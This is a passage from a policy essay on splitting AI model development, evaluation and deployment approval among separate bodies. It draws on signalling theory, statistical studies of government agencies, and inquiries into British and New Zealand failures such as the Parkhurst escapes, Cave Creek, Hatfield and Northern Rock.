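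Suppose that a model's safety is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the government wants to give it a matching amount of freedom. The developer always wants somewhat more. Suppose also that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred outcome. If the developer wants 5 points more than the government does, the most informative report that the government can believe has three grades, covering about 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. If the developer wants 10 points more, there are two grades, with the boundary at 30. At 25 points, the government learns nothing from the developer's report. Finer grades would not be believable, because a developer whose model falls just below a boundary would claim the higher grade. The top grade is also the widest, so reports are least precise for the models that the developer rates safest.

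This theory concerns claims that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an approach in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Beniers and colleagues describe a 1986 analysis by Milgrom and Roberts in which a sophisticated decision maker draws conclusions from missing information. A less sophisticated one learns only what people choose to present, so benefits from hearing several parties with opposing interests.

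Test logs, transcripts and direct access to a model can let others check a developer's claims. Such evidence matters more when the jobs are separate, because each handover adds another party that may misreport. An evaluator that wants to keep its client, or to look tough, has its own reason to slant its report to the deployment authority.

### Authority without information

A deployment authority can have a veto and still control very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An uninformed superior will often accept an informed subordinate's recommendation, as long as their interests are close enough that accepting it is better than guessing. The subordinate then has the real authority. New Public Management (NPM) reforms that left policy with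 a ministry and moved delivery to an agency ran this risk, because the knowledge tended to move to the agency too.

Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce would have formal authority to suspend a model. But the developer and the evaluator it hired would know far more about the model, and a department with few specialists would find it hard to reject their account. Its approval would then only formalize a decision that the company had effectively made.

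Authority also affects how much people choose to learn. Someone who expects a superior to overrule them has less reason to gather information. A developer that lost the release decision might therefore invest less in its own tests, while an agency that gained it would have more reason to build expertise. Requiring the developer to demonstrate safety before approval would reduce the developer's incentive to test less, since it would need good tests to get approval.

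### Many hands

Dividing a decision can also make it harder to say who was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many people contribute to a government decision, so each can plausibly deny having caused the result.

Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise. On this view, the fact that many people took part doesn't excuse any of them. He rejected the common responses of blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the problem, and blaming everyone collectively, which treats a minor contributor like the person who did most of the damage.

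Dividing the jobs would require a record of what the developer disclosed, what the evaluator concluded and what the deployment authority read before it decided. Otherwise, if an approved model caused harm, each body could blame another. Three separate bodies might leave a clearer record than one company would, because they would have to write down what colleagues can settle in conversation.

### Independence and access

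More independent evaluators often have less access. An insider knows where to look but has reasons to keep quiet, while an outsider can speak more freely but may never see the problem. An illustrative calculation, using invented numbers, combines these effects by treating the chance of stopping a dangerous model as the product of three probabilities: that the evaluator detects the danger, that it reports the danger honestly, and that someone with authority acts on the report.

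| Evaluator | Detection | Honest reporting | Action | Chance of stopping the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Outsider with poor access | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Outsider with good access | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Outsider with good access but a poor handover | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Making the evaluator independent barely helps unless it also has good access. An outsider is more honest but misses more, and these two effects almost cancel out. Nearly all of the improvement comes from good access.

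A poor handover can cancel that improvement. The report might arrive after the release, leave out the details that show how serious the danger is, or use a threshold that the deployment authority doesn't recognize. If any of these reduces the chance of action from 0.9 to 0.5, the well-informed outsider does worse than the insider. The two do equally well when the chance is about 0.53.

The ranking depends heavily on the insider's honesty, which experiments on auditors can help to estimate. If insiders reported danger more than about 84 percent of the time, they would do better than even the outsider with good access. The outsider also loses its advantage over the insider if fear of losing access pushes its rate of honest reporting below about 56 percent. Lefebvre and Martimort argue in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures* that the scope for capture depends on whether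 an agency and an interest group share information. Access gives the evaluator information that the developer also has but the legislature lacks.

A government can use both evaluators. If the insider and the well-informed outsider both test the model, their failures are independent and they report to the same authority, the chance of stopping it rises to 0.78. This favours adding an outside evaluation to the developer's own tests instead of replacing them. But consulting both is not always best. Park and Squintani (2024) analysed a leader who can consult an adviser with similar goals but weak information, a better-informed adviser with more bias, or both. They found that even a small cost of consulting can force the leader to choose between them.

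Spreading specialists too thin is one such drawback. If two bodies split the few people who can test a frontier model, each might end up with the detection rate of the outsider with poor access. Laffont tentatively advised poor countries with few trained regulators to start with centralized regulation and simple rules, train more people, and divide the work later. ARI's plan follows much the same order, beginning with government examiners and bringing in private ones as capacity grows. Laffont also found that countries with weak institutions often have the most to gain from separating regulators, but that the same weaknesses make it harder to keep those regulators from colluding.

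## Statistical studies of agencies split off from ministries

Governments have created enough agencies since the 1980s for researchers to look for the gains and losses that theory predicts. *The Proliferation of Autonomous Agencies* (Meijer, 2016), a review of Sjors Overman's dissertation, reports that agencies handle more than 70 percent of executive tasks in Sweden, Romania, the Netherlands and the UK.

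### More evidence on management than on results

Dan found 72 studies of agencies in a database of 519 studies of New Public Management reforms in Europe. Only 26 of the 72 had evidence on outputs, such as lessons taught or licences issued, or on outcomes, such as better health. Five of the 72, or 7 percent, had evidence on outcomes.

Dan then examined 28 of the studies closely, choosing them mainly for the strength of their methods. Thirteen of them (46 percent) reported problems with coordination, fragmentation or organizational stability, by far the most common type of problem. This is a count of studies, so it doesn't show how likely a new agency is to cause such problems or how serious they would be. Dan also points out that researchers often described poor coordination without documenting the harm it did.

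The findings on management were more favourable. Agencies in Austria, the Netherlands and the UK became more attentive to their users, and some Flemish and Dutch agencies innovated more. French regional hospital agencies, which the central government controlled tightly, had less freedom to manage, but coordination between health services improved.

Evidence on efficiency was weaker. Evaluators credited Austrian agencies with efficiency gains, but mostly because the agencies employed fewer people. Dan argues that lower staffing shows savings, but that judging efficiency also requires measuring how much work the agencies did. The effect of the split is also hard to isolate, because an agency may get new technology, new managers and a budget cut around the time it leaves the ministry.

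### Better accountability for targets, worse communication

Accountability or transparency improved in six of the studies Dan examined and declined in two. In Austria, agencies' shadow budgets made their activities harder to follow. Most of the improvements were in Sweden and the UK, and Dan attributes such gains to clear reporting rules and performance measures that outsiders could understand.

An agency can become more accountable while its ministry learns less about its work. In 2002 the UK's Office for Public Service Reform found that agency chief executives had become more clearly accountable for meeting their targets within budget. But it found that ministries and agencies had grown apart and communicated less, and that some agencies pursued their own targets so strongly that policy became harder to coordinate.

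Pollitt and colleagues, whose work Dan reviews, compared prisons, forestry, weather services and social security in Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Agencies in all four countries produced more performance indicators, but ministries made little use of them to steer the agencies. A busy deployment authority could similarly make little use of an AI evaluator's regular reports.

Reformers had expected audits, indicators and financial incentives to replace older forms of ministerial control. *Accountability after structural disaggregation* (2015), a survey of 342 agencies in six countries, identified four accountability arrangements. Which one an agency had depended mainly on its country's administrative system and on the type of agency. *Public sector accountability styles in Europe* (Schillemans, Overman and Flinders, 2024) compared the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the UK.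 Earlier research had found that national styles had partly converged but also persisted. A country that copies another's AI oversight body may therefore not get the same accountability.

### Better purchases by agencies

Nearly every public body buys things, so researchers can use purchasing to compare agencies that do very different work. *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending* (Cingolani and Fazekas, 2019) studies about 14,000 contracts that 99 agencies in Germany, Spain and the UK awarded between 2006 and 2016. It matches these with contracts from the rest of central government in the same country and year, for similar products of similar value. It measures value for money as the winning bidder's discount from a reference price, usually the most the government was willing to pay.

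Cingolani and Fazekas's main comparison used 2,784 matched pairs of contracts. Agencies obtained an average discount of 9.4 percent, against 6.6 percent for the other central bodies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 1.8 to 3.9 percentage points. They estimate that the three countries saved about €1.7 billion in total. The results differed greatly between countries.

| Country | Discount, other central bodies | Discount, agencies | Difference in points | Matched pairs |
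|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1.4% | 1.7% | +0.3 | 357 |
| Germany | 4.3% | 3.5% | −0.8 | 1,220 |
| Spain | 10.4% | 17.7% | +7.3 | 1,207 |
| All three | 6.6% | 9.4% | +2.8 | 2,784 |

Only the Spanish difference is statistically significant, and it accounts for the whole average gain. In the British and German contracts combined, agencies obtained discounts about half a point smaller than the other bodies did. This fits poorly with the idea that agencies do best where governments adopt NPM most fully, because Cingolani and Fazekas had expected the UK to be the clearest example. British agencies attracted about two more bidders per contract but took about 48 days longer to choose a winner.

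Agencies at least six years old obtained discounts 5.2 points larger than comparable central bodies did, while younger agencies' discounts were only 2.0 points larger. Cingolani and Fazekas conclude that professional skill takes time to develop. However, they did not follow a fixed group of agencies as it aged, and Spain closed or reabsorbed many of its new agencies within a few years. If governments tend to close the weakest agencies, the older ones will look better on average even if none has improved.

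Evidence from Québec suggests that gains may also run out. *The longer-run performance effects of agencification* (Vining, Laurin and Weimer, 2014) followed 13 agencies over ten years and found that their efficiency rose at a slowing rate and eventually levelled off. *The Long-run Performance of Decentralized Agencies* (Laurin, Quenneville and Thibodeau) found that the finances of 16 agencies improved between 2002 and 2007, but their output, productivity and service quality stayed flat. Both samples are small, and neither result suggests that an agency will keep improving simply because it is separate.

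Independence and scrutiny may have opposite effects on performance. Cingolani and Fazekas describe a study of 44 Korean agencies by Kim and Cho, who found that freedom over staff and money was associated with worse performance, while performance assessment and control over results were associated with better performance. In Japan, by contrast, Yamamoto found that officials associated operational freedom with better performance. The Japanese results came from officials' recollections of how performance had changed, which may be biased in favor of a reform the officials like.

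### Less efficient governments

Comparisons of whole countries are less favourable to agencies. *Agencification and Public Sector Performance* (Overman and van Thiel, 2016) compared 20 countries and found that those that relied more on agencies had lower public-sector output and efficiency. According to Cingolani and Fazekas, one of its measures divided a government performance score by government spending as a share of national income. *Lessen uit verzelfstandiging* (Overman, 2017), a Dutch article on lessons from these reforms, adds that the relationship persisted after adjustment for public spending, the regulatory burden and the balance between state and market provision.

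This evidence has serious weaknesses. The data capture countries at one point in time, so they can't show whether agencies caused the poor performance. Meijer suggests that some post-communist countries may have created agencies because their central bureaucracies already worked badly, and then lacked the skills and resources to manage them. The negative relationship also appears only in recent years. In seven of eight sectors where governments had created agencies before 1980, agencies were associated with better public-sector performance. Meijer attributes this to governments first creating agencies for tasks that suited a market-like approach and later extending the model to tasks that did not. Overman presented the results to a panel of experts, who disputed many of them.

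The purchasing study and the 20-country study can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government spends €10 billion a year and that its agencies make purchases with a total reference price of €1 billion. If the agencies get discounts 2.8 percentage points larger than ministries would, they save €28 million. But separate personnel offices, extra monitoring and meetings between agencies might add 0.5 percent to total government spending, or €50 million. The government as a whole would then be €22 million worse off, despite the agencies' larger discounts.

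Cingolani and Fazekas acknowledge that they left out the costs of setting up agencies, controlling their results and coordinating a more fragmented government. Their comparison may also mislead if a ministry's best buyers move to a new agency. The agency may then get larger discounts and the ministry smaller ones, which would increase the agency's advantage even if the government gained nothing overall.

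The purchasing study has the stronger design because it compares similar contracts in the same country and year. Overman and van Thiel ask the more important question, but they cover only 20 countries and are less able to separate cause from effect. The two studies are a reason to doubt any evaluation of AI oversight based only on how well each body does its own job. An evaluator could become better at finding dangers while the wider system became slower to act on them.

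### Thirty years of British reform

In *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015), Hood and Dixon examined three decades of reform in UK central government, including the large-scale creation of agencies. Contrary to the reformers' hopes, running costs rose substantially in real terms, and complaints and legal challenges increased sharply.

The University of Oxford's *What Do We Have to Show for Thirty Years of Makeovers* reports that running costs in civil departments rose by about two-fifths after inflation between 1980 and 2010, even though the civil service lost a third of its staff. The wage bill stayed roughly the same, and the increase came from other items such as consultants and information technology. Legal challenges to government roughly doubled between the 1980s and the 1990s. After that, challenges over immigration continued to rise steeply, while the rest were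 fairly stable.

Agencies were only part of these changes, and we cannot observe what would have happened in the UK without the reforms. Complaints may also have risen because people found it easier to complain or became less willing to accept poor treatment. Legal challenges that succeeded or got past the first stage increased much less, which suggests that the total overstates any decline in the quality of decisions. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the promise of a government that worked better and cost less.

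Successive reforms also changed how departments reported their spending, so even experts could not always tell whether costs had fallen or moved to another category. A government that creates an AI oversight body could avoid this problem by choosing a few measures beforehand, such as delays, staff costs and disputed findings, and keeping their definitions fixed.

In *The Effects of New Public Management on the Quality of Public Services*, the introduction to a set of studies of NPM, Lapuente and Van de Walle conclude that the success of the reforms depended on the administrative, political and policy context. They find that NPM was neither as harmful as critics feared nor as beneficial as supporters promised. They also note that few systematic tests exist, even though NPM's supporters put so much weight on measurement.

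### Whose signals officials heed

Norwegian surveys give unusually direct evidence of how separation changes officials' behaviour. *Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy*, by Egeberg and Trondal, uses about 8,100 responses from officials in ministries and agencies in 1986, 1996 and 2006. The surveys asked officials how important different signals and considerations were in their work. The table shows the percentage who considered each one important.

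| Signal or consideration | Officials in | 1986 | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leadership | Ministries | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| | Agencies | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| Professional considerations | Ministries | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| | Agencies | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Users, clients and affected parties | Ministries | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| | Agencies | 80% | 71% | 77% |

Norwegian agency officials paid less attention to politicians than ministry officials did, even when they had similar tasks. In 2006, among officials who spent much of their time drafting laws and other rules, 96 percent of those in ministries considered political signals important, against 76 percent of those in agencies. The gap also remained when Egeberg and Trondal compared officials of similar rank or in fields with similar levels of public debate. The gap already existed in 1986, before New Public Management had much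 influence in Norway, so it seems to come from the separation itself rather than from any particular reform doctrine. Growing public debate made agency officials more attentive to politics, which probably explains the narrowing of the gap by 2006 better than New Public Management does.

These are officials' own descriptions of their behaviour. People who care about politics may also choose to work in ministries, in which case the structure would explain less of the gap than it appears to. The evidence also comes only from Norway, which has reformed fairly cautiously. But the pattern held for two decades, and response rates were between 59 and 72 percent, respectable for surveys of this kind.

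Whether the gap is a problem depends on the task. An AI evaluator that is less attentive to ministers might find it easier to report that a politically favoured company's model is dangerous. But agency officials also gave more weight to users, clients and affected parties, who can include companies as well as citizens. An AI evaluator would probably deal with the developer more often than with any other affected party, so distance from politicians could leave it closer to the industry.

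Ministries can recover some influence over agencies by keeping expertise of their own. In 2006, 72 percent of agency officials whose ministry had a unit with work overlapping the agency's considered political signals important, against 47 percent of those whose ministry had no such unit. Adjusting for tasks, rank and public debate weakened this association but did not eliminate it. For AI, this favours giving the deployment authority a few specialists of its own who can question an evaluator's findings, even if the overlap looks wasteful.

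### Who takes the blame

Politicians may also create agencies so that someone else has to answer for failures. In 2002 Norway's central government took over the public hospitals and placed them under semi-autonomous health enterprises. Mortensen (2013), in *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects*, examined more than 1,200 newspaper articles about health care from before and after the reform. The central authorities received less blame in the coverage for health-care problems after the reform, even though the central government now owned the hospitals. The drop came after a delay.

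Mortensen found that the shift was substantial and persisted when he varied the statistical model. But he studied one reform in one country, so other changes in Norwegian politics or journalism may have contributed. Newspaper coverage also reflects whom journalists and their sources blame, which may differ from whom voters blame. Because the effect was delayed, a study of the first year or two after a reform could easily miss it.

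Surveys of citizens suggest something similar. *Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens?* (Overman 2017) combined European Social Survey data with experts' assessments of how far 15 countries had delegated tax collection and policing to agencies. Overman found no support for the theories that agencies please citizens by being more responsive or by making more credible commitments. But where an agency collected taxes, dissatisfied users tended to blame the agency and were less dissatisfied with the government. Countries that delegate tax collection may differ from the others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence of causation than a randomized experiment could provide.

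Ministers who blame an agency for failures may still take the credit when things go well. Overman recalls that Dutch ministers repeatedly blamed the state-owned rail company ProRail for faulty track switches and cancelled trains, but the ministry claimed the credit when rail works around Utrecht cost less than planned. He argues that the distance between ministries and agencies also makes it harder for parliament to scrutinize the service. Blame shifting can then reduce accountability because the minister escapes criticism and parliament has less control over the agency being blamed.

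Managers can also blame politicians. *Agencification and Blame Shifting* (Mortensen, 2016) follows the transformation of Denmark's national railway company from 1995 to 2007. It examines how readily the company's managers blamed their political superiors when the company was criticized, and how ministers and members of parliament assigned blame in turn. A study of one company can't establish a general pattern, but researchers could use the same method for AI. They could record whom the developer, the evaluator and the deployment authority each blame after an incident, and whether this changes when a government gives these jobs to separate bodies.

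How responsibilities are divided may also matter. Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues note in *Blame Shifting and Blame Obfuscation* that researchers had generally assumed, but seldom tested, that delegation helps governments avoid blame. They studied media coverage of two contested EU policies to see whether the effect depends on the kind of delegation. Both outcomes in their title could occur in AI oversight. After a disaster, the public could blame a single agency that had approved every model, whereas sharing the decision among several bodies would bring back Thompson's problem of many hands.

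### Average effects and rare disasters

A new AI oversight body would count as young in the purchasing study for its first six years, a long time in a field where capabilities change within months. Meijer's point about early and late agencies is also relevant, because the work of evaluating frontier models is hard to measure and has little in common with the market-like services that seem to have suited agencies best. There is no obvious reason for AI oversight to escape the communication problems that were common in Europe.

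But the main purpose of separating the jobs is to prevent rare catastrophes, and averages from routine services provide little evidence about whether separation does that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one frontier release in 1,000 causes a catastrophe when the developer does all three jobs, and one in 2,000 when separate bodies do them. The chance of no catastrophe in 100 releases is about 90 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that either arrangement was safer. Researchers would need roughly 47,000 releases under each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

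Researchers could learn more by producing events on purpose, for example by planting known dangers in test models and counting how often each arrangement catches them and stops the release. If one arrangement succeeded 60 percent of the time and another 80 percent, about 80 trials of each would give the same chance of detecting the difference. Planted dangers may be easier to find than ones nobody has thought of, and officials may behave differently if they suspect a drill. But the trials would test the whole process from detection to decision, which none of the studies of agencies did.

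## Case histories of divided public services

Public inquiries can trace a warning from the person who noticed a danger to the person who could have stopped it, which the statistical studies of agencies could not do. Inquiries into four failures in Britain and New Zealand between 1994 and 2007 left this kind of record.

Case histories are a poor guide to how often division causes failure. Governments hold inquiries after disasters such as a train crash or the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, so a service that divided the same work and ran without incident leaves no such record. *The Bureaucrat Who Fell Under a Bus* (Polidano, 1999) cites a count by Robin Mountfield, a senior British civil servant, who found serious problems in only two of 124 executive agencies. Mountfield helped oversee the agencies and had some interest in a low number, but anyone who read only about the two famous cases would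 badly misjudge the other 122.

Case histories of disasters in divided services cannot show on their own whether division made the disasters more likely. Suppose that four disasters occur among 100 divided services and four among 100 undivided ones. Inquiries will probably find messages lost between bodies in the first group and between departments of the same body in the second, because large organizations lose messages all the time and inquiries work backward from the disaster. Someone who read only the reports on the divided services would blame the division, although it had made no difference. Case histories can still show that a mechanism exists and how it works step by step, which is often enough to design against it.

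### The prison escapes of 1994 and 1995

The Prison Service for England and Wales became an executive agency on 1 April 1993 (Hansard, 1998). According to Polidano, the change was meant to give prison managers more autonomy, after several inquiries had asked ministers to intervene less. The Home Secretary kept responsibility for policy, while a director general, Derek Lewis, ran the prisons and answered for meeting published targets. Lewis had turned around media companies but had never worked in government or managed a prison.

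In September 1994 six prisoners in the highest risk category escaped from Whitemoor prison and shot a guard on their way out. On 3 January 1995 three more escaped from Parkhurst, on the Isle of Wight, and stayed free for five days.

The chief inspector of prisons, Stephen Tumim, had found such serious problems at Parkhurst that he wrote to Lewis before he had even left the prison, with a copy to the Home Secretary, Michael Howard. Howard told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1995) that he immediately asked Lewis for a full report, and that Lewis assured him the service had carried out all of Tumim's recommendations. But General Sir John Learmont, whom Howard asked to investigate, found that Parkhurst had disregarded the service's own security manual. Tumim's warning had reached the minister as well as the manager who could fix the prison, but by Howard's account, the assurance he received came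 from that manager, whose own work was in question.

Technical information also became inaccurate as it passed up to Howard. In January he told Parliament that geophones, which detect ground vibrations, would not work at Parkhurst during construction. Jack Straw, the opposition spokesman, said Learmont had found that they could have worked and would have made the escape impossible. Howard replied that he had no expertise in geophones and had passed on what he understood at the time.

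The agency's targets gave little sign of trouble. Polidano reports that Lewis received a substantial bonus in 1994 after the service met 15 of its 16 targets. In a letter to Howard, published as *Your objectives were achieved* (1995), Lewis pointed out that the service had since achieved every objective Howard had set for it. Learmont counted one statement of purpose, one vision, five values, six goals, seven strategic priorities and eight performance indicators, and called the result "a recipe for total confusion".

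Howard dismissed Lewis on 16 October 1995, the day he published Learmont's report. He told the Commons that Learmont had not attributed the escape to any of his policy decisions. Straw called the line between policy and operations "wholly artificial", and there was evidence for this in the finding by Learmont's team that the service had sent ministers just over 1,000 documents in 83 working days. According to a House of Lords debate in Hansard (1995), Learmont accepted that this was an exceptional period of escapes and riots, but thought that senior managers should have been concentrating on solving the problem, "not merely explaining it".

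Howard reasonably answered that he could not account to Parliament for the prisons unless he knew what was happening in them, and he denied that ministers had produced the flood of paper that reached prison governors. But Lewis sued for wrongful dismissal, and the Home Office settled for £280,000. In 1997 Ann Widdecombe, Howard's former prisons minister, said Howard had put strong pressure on Lewis to suspend Parkhurst's governor. Straw had earlier complained that Howard repeatedly called this decision operational. The Independent's *Power without responsibility* reported that two non-executive directors of the Prisons Board resigned over Lewis's dismissal.

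The government kept the agency. Learmont had wanted to give it more operational independence, while the Labour ministers who took office in 1997 said they had taken "proper ministerial responsibility" for it. A review in 1999 reaffirmed its status (Hansard, 2000). Straw, by then Home Secretary, told Parliament that physical security had greatly improved and escapes had dropped significantly (Hansard, 1999). This suggests the split was not the main cause of the escapes, since security had been poor before Lewis arrived and improved without a return to direct control. The split did more damage after the escapes, when it let the minister and the manager argue over who was to blame.

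An AI evaluator could find itself in Lewis's position. A deployment authority under pressure to approve a model might call the evaluator every day, urge it to drop the slower tests and, after an accident, say the choice of tests was a technical matter for the evaluator. A public log of the authority's requests would make that harder. Tumim's letter suggests another precaution. If a developer says it has fixed a problem, someone else should rerun the test before the authority accepts the claim.

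### The platform at Cave Creek

On 28 April 1995, a viewing platform built by the Department of Conservation collapsed above Cave Creek, on the west coast of New Zealand's South Island. A group of polytechnic students and a manager from the department were on it. It fell about 30 metres, and 14 people died. An engineer told the Commission of Inquiry, led by Judge Graeme Noble, that the platform could not safely carry more than two or three people.

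The government had created the department in 1987 from parts of three older ones. A restructuring the next year removed a tier of district offices and separated policy more clearly from operations. Head office would concentrate on strategy, regional offices would supply specialist advice, and field centres would do the practical work. Permanent staff fell from about 2,200 to 1,250. Noble found that the new department was "malformed at birth" and had kept neither the skilled people who designed and built the old Forest Service's structures nor the careful system they worked under.

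The Building Act of 1991 created another division by requiring government departments, for the first time, to get consent from local councils for what they built. Buller District Council could have stopped the platform, but only if it had formally learned that the platform needed consent.

The platform's lack of building consent nearly came to light twice. In September 1993 councillors and council staff toured the site. The official in charge of the council's building inspectors stood on the new platform but took it for part of the boardwalk and didn't consider whether it had consent. In July 1994 a visiting advisory board was standing on the platform when someone asked whether it had consent. Bruce Watson, the regional head of the department, told his staff to check.

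The task then passed from the field centre manager to a conservation officer, who asked an exchange student to draw the finished structure. The student could not see under the deck, and her plans showed piles and nails that did not exist. The regional works officer, who had never seen the platform, prepared an application and phoned the council in October. He got the impression that the council did not give consent for completed structures, and wrote this across the form. He later mentioned the problem to the only registered engineer in the department, who thought it was an administrative matter. When the platform fell, the form was still on the works officer's desk, and a sign limiting the platform to five people was in a workshop.

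The day before the collapse, a guide noticed the front of the platform move. She told the new field centre manager, Stephen O'Dea, and persuaded him to come and look at it with the next day's group, and he was one of those killed.

Several people along this chain knew that something was missing but thought it was only paperwork. Noble concluded that if anyone had filed an application, it should quickly have led the council to close the platform.

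Responsibility was just as hard to trace. The deputy head of the department thought regional heads should have set up a system for managing building projects. The head, Bill Mansfield, was unaware of this and thought field centre managers were responsible for getting consents. The manager at the time had not known that a platform legally counted as a building. Noble found that the department had been negligent but that no individual was responsible. He also suspected that pressure to meet annual budgets had pushed aside any proper concern for what the spending achieved.

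NZHistory records that nobody faced prosecution, that the families received $2.6 million and that the department closed 106 platforms for inspection, 15 of which needed repairs. Watson resigned. North & South's *Cave Creek* (2025) reports that the minister, Denis Marshall, gave up the conservation portfolio the following year but stayed in the Cabinet, and objects that Noble in effect exonerated everyone despite ample evidence of negligence. Grant Cameron, a lawyer for the families, thought there should have been prosecutions up to the highest levels of the department, according to NZ On Screen. Until Parliament changed the law in 2002, health and safety law did not expose government departments to prosecution as it did companies.

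Noble treated the department's shortage of money and staff as important background but not as the cause, because the department could have postponed the platform. Government funding for the department had fallen by 18 percent in eight years, and the regional office was limited to 112.5 permanent staff when an earlier review had estimated that it needed 137. The split between policy and operations coincided with a merger, heavy job losses and a new building law, so the failure can't be blamed on the split alone. The same regional office had obtained consent for another platform, at Cape Foulwind, in 1993, and Noble thought it was a matter of chance whether a project followed a proper procedure.

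Cave Creek partly supports separating the builder from the approver, because the council's inspectors would probably have caught what the department missed. The separation failed because the approver waited for an application. An AI deployment authority would be in the same position if it learned of a model only when the developer asked to release it. A developer might use a dangerous model internally for months, or decide that an upgraded model was not a new one, and its staff might treat the missing approval as a formality. The authority would therefore need its own register of models and the right to inspect them without an application.

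### New Zealand's second thoughts

In 2001 New Zealand's government asked whether it had divided its public service too much. The Advisory Group on the Review of the Centre (2001) concluded that the large number of agencies made coordination harder, spread skilled people too thinly and blurred accountability for some issues. It recommended merging some agencies and reviewing the places where reformers had separated policy from operations.

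The group also found that separate agencies had a sharper focus and fewer conflicting functions, that the quality of service had generally risen, and that financial reporting had become clearer and cheaper. It thought the system was a reasonable one to build on. These judgements carry less weight than measurements would, because the group was small, included the heads of the three central agencies, and had only a few months to work. But it had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a system that its members helped to run.

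The New Zealand government reunited policy and operations across the social services, and the resulting Ministry of Social Development became the largest department, according to *Changes in structural design in the New Zealand social services sector*.

### The broken rail at Hatfield

Britain broke up its state railway in the mid-1990s. A new company, Railtrack, owned the track but paid contractors to inspect and repair it. At Hatfield, north of London, Balfour Beatty maintained the line and another contractor was responsible for replacing worn-out rail.

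On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail shattered under an express train travelling at about 115 miles an hour, and four people died. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known for months that the rail was in poor condition and had agreed that it needed replacing. The new rail had been lying beside the track since the spring, but nobody slowed the trains down in the meantime. The official investigation's final report, in 2006, blamed Balfour Beatty for managing the inspection and maintenance badly, and Railtrack for poor management of its contractor.

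After the crash, Railtrack did not know how many other rails had similar cracks, because it had left much of the knowledge of its track to contractors. So it imposed more than a thousand emergency speed restrictions, which disrupted the railway for months. The cost helped to push the company into insolvency proceedings a year later. After a second fatal derailment, at Potters Bar, on track that a different contractor maintained, Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, announced in 2003 that it would take all routine maintenance in-house.

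Prosecutors charged both companies and several of their managers, but none of the managers was convicted. Balfour Beatty paid a £7.5 million fine after an appeal, and Network Rail paid £3.5 million for Railtrack's part.

The undivided railway had disasters too. In 1988 a signal failure at Clapham Junction killed 35 people because a British Rail technician had left a loose wire in place and nobody had checked the work. Bringing maintenance back in-house did not end such failures. In 2007 one passenger died when a train derailed at Grayrigg, in Cumbria, after Network Rail's own staff had missed a scheduled inspection of the points. The statistician Andrew Evans compared accidents before and after privatization and found no sign that the railway had become more dangerous. Hatfield is therefore weak evidence that contracting out made accidents more likely, but better evidence that Railtrack could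 no longer judge its contractors' work.

The rail beside the track is the most useful detail for AI. Suppose an evaluator reports that users can get around a model's safeguards, the developer promises a fix within two months and the deployment authority notes the promise. All three bodies have responded, but the flawed model remains in use. A default restriction could limit its use until the fix is in place, and the authority could lift the restriction if the risk turned out to be small. The authority would also need to know which other models share the flaw. Otherwise it might have to choose, as Railtrack did, between restricting almost everything and restricting nothing.

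### Three authorities and one bank

The Labour government elected in 1997 moved bank supervision from the Bank of England to what became the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA supervised individual firms, the Bank looked after the stability of the financial system and could lend in an emergency, and the Treasury was responsible for the law and for any use of public money. A published memorandum set out who did what.

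Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north of England, tested the arrangement in 2007. It raised most of its money from financial markets rather than savers, so it was in serious danger if those markets stopped lending. The Bank had warned that spring that banks in general were relying more on this kind of funding. The FSA supervised Northern Rock, but its internal audit later found that the supervision had been thin. The last full assessment of the lender's risks was in early 2006, the next was not due for three years, and the supervisors had not set a programme for reducing those risks. The Bank had given the general warning and the FSA had the knowledge of Northern Rock, but nobody made the lender change course.

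The markets froze on 9 August. Northern Rock told the FSA within days, and the FSA quickly told the other two. All three authorities therefore knew of the danger about a month before the public did. They spent much of that month hoping for a private rescue or a sale, which fell through. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked for emergency support, and savers queued to withdraw their money. They had good reason, because deposit insurance fully covered only the first £2,000. The run eased only after the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed their deposits on 17 September. The government nationalized the bank the following February.

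In January 2008 the House of Commons Treasury Committee severely criticized the FSA and complained that nobody had clearly been in charge of the response. But it held the bank's directors mainly responsible. The bank's chairman and chief executive left, as did a senior FSA official, but no minister resigned. The FSA later fined two former executives for misreporting mortgage arrears.

A single authority might not have done better. The Bank of England was still supervising banks when BCCI, an international bank with widespread fraud, closed in 1991 and when Barings collapsed in 1995. In 2013 the government partly reversed the split by replacing the Financial Services Authority (FSA) with two bodies, one at the Bank of England to supervise the soundness of banks and a separate one to regulate how firms treat their customers. This reunited the tasks that needed the same information in a crisis,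 while keeping a task that might conflict with them separate.

Oversight of Northern Rock failed in two ways that are easy to confuse. Before August, nobody combined what the Bank knew about the markets with what the FSA could have learned about the lender. After August, all three authorities had the essential facts, but each needed something from the others before it could act. AI oversight could fail in both ways. An evaluator might know that a model can find serious software flaws, while an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group is using it. Even after they share this, the evaluator may wait for the body that authorizes deployment to decide, while that body waits for a firmer finding. A rule agreed beforehand could specify who decides in the first 24 hours and what happens to the model if nobody does.

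### The return of NHS England

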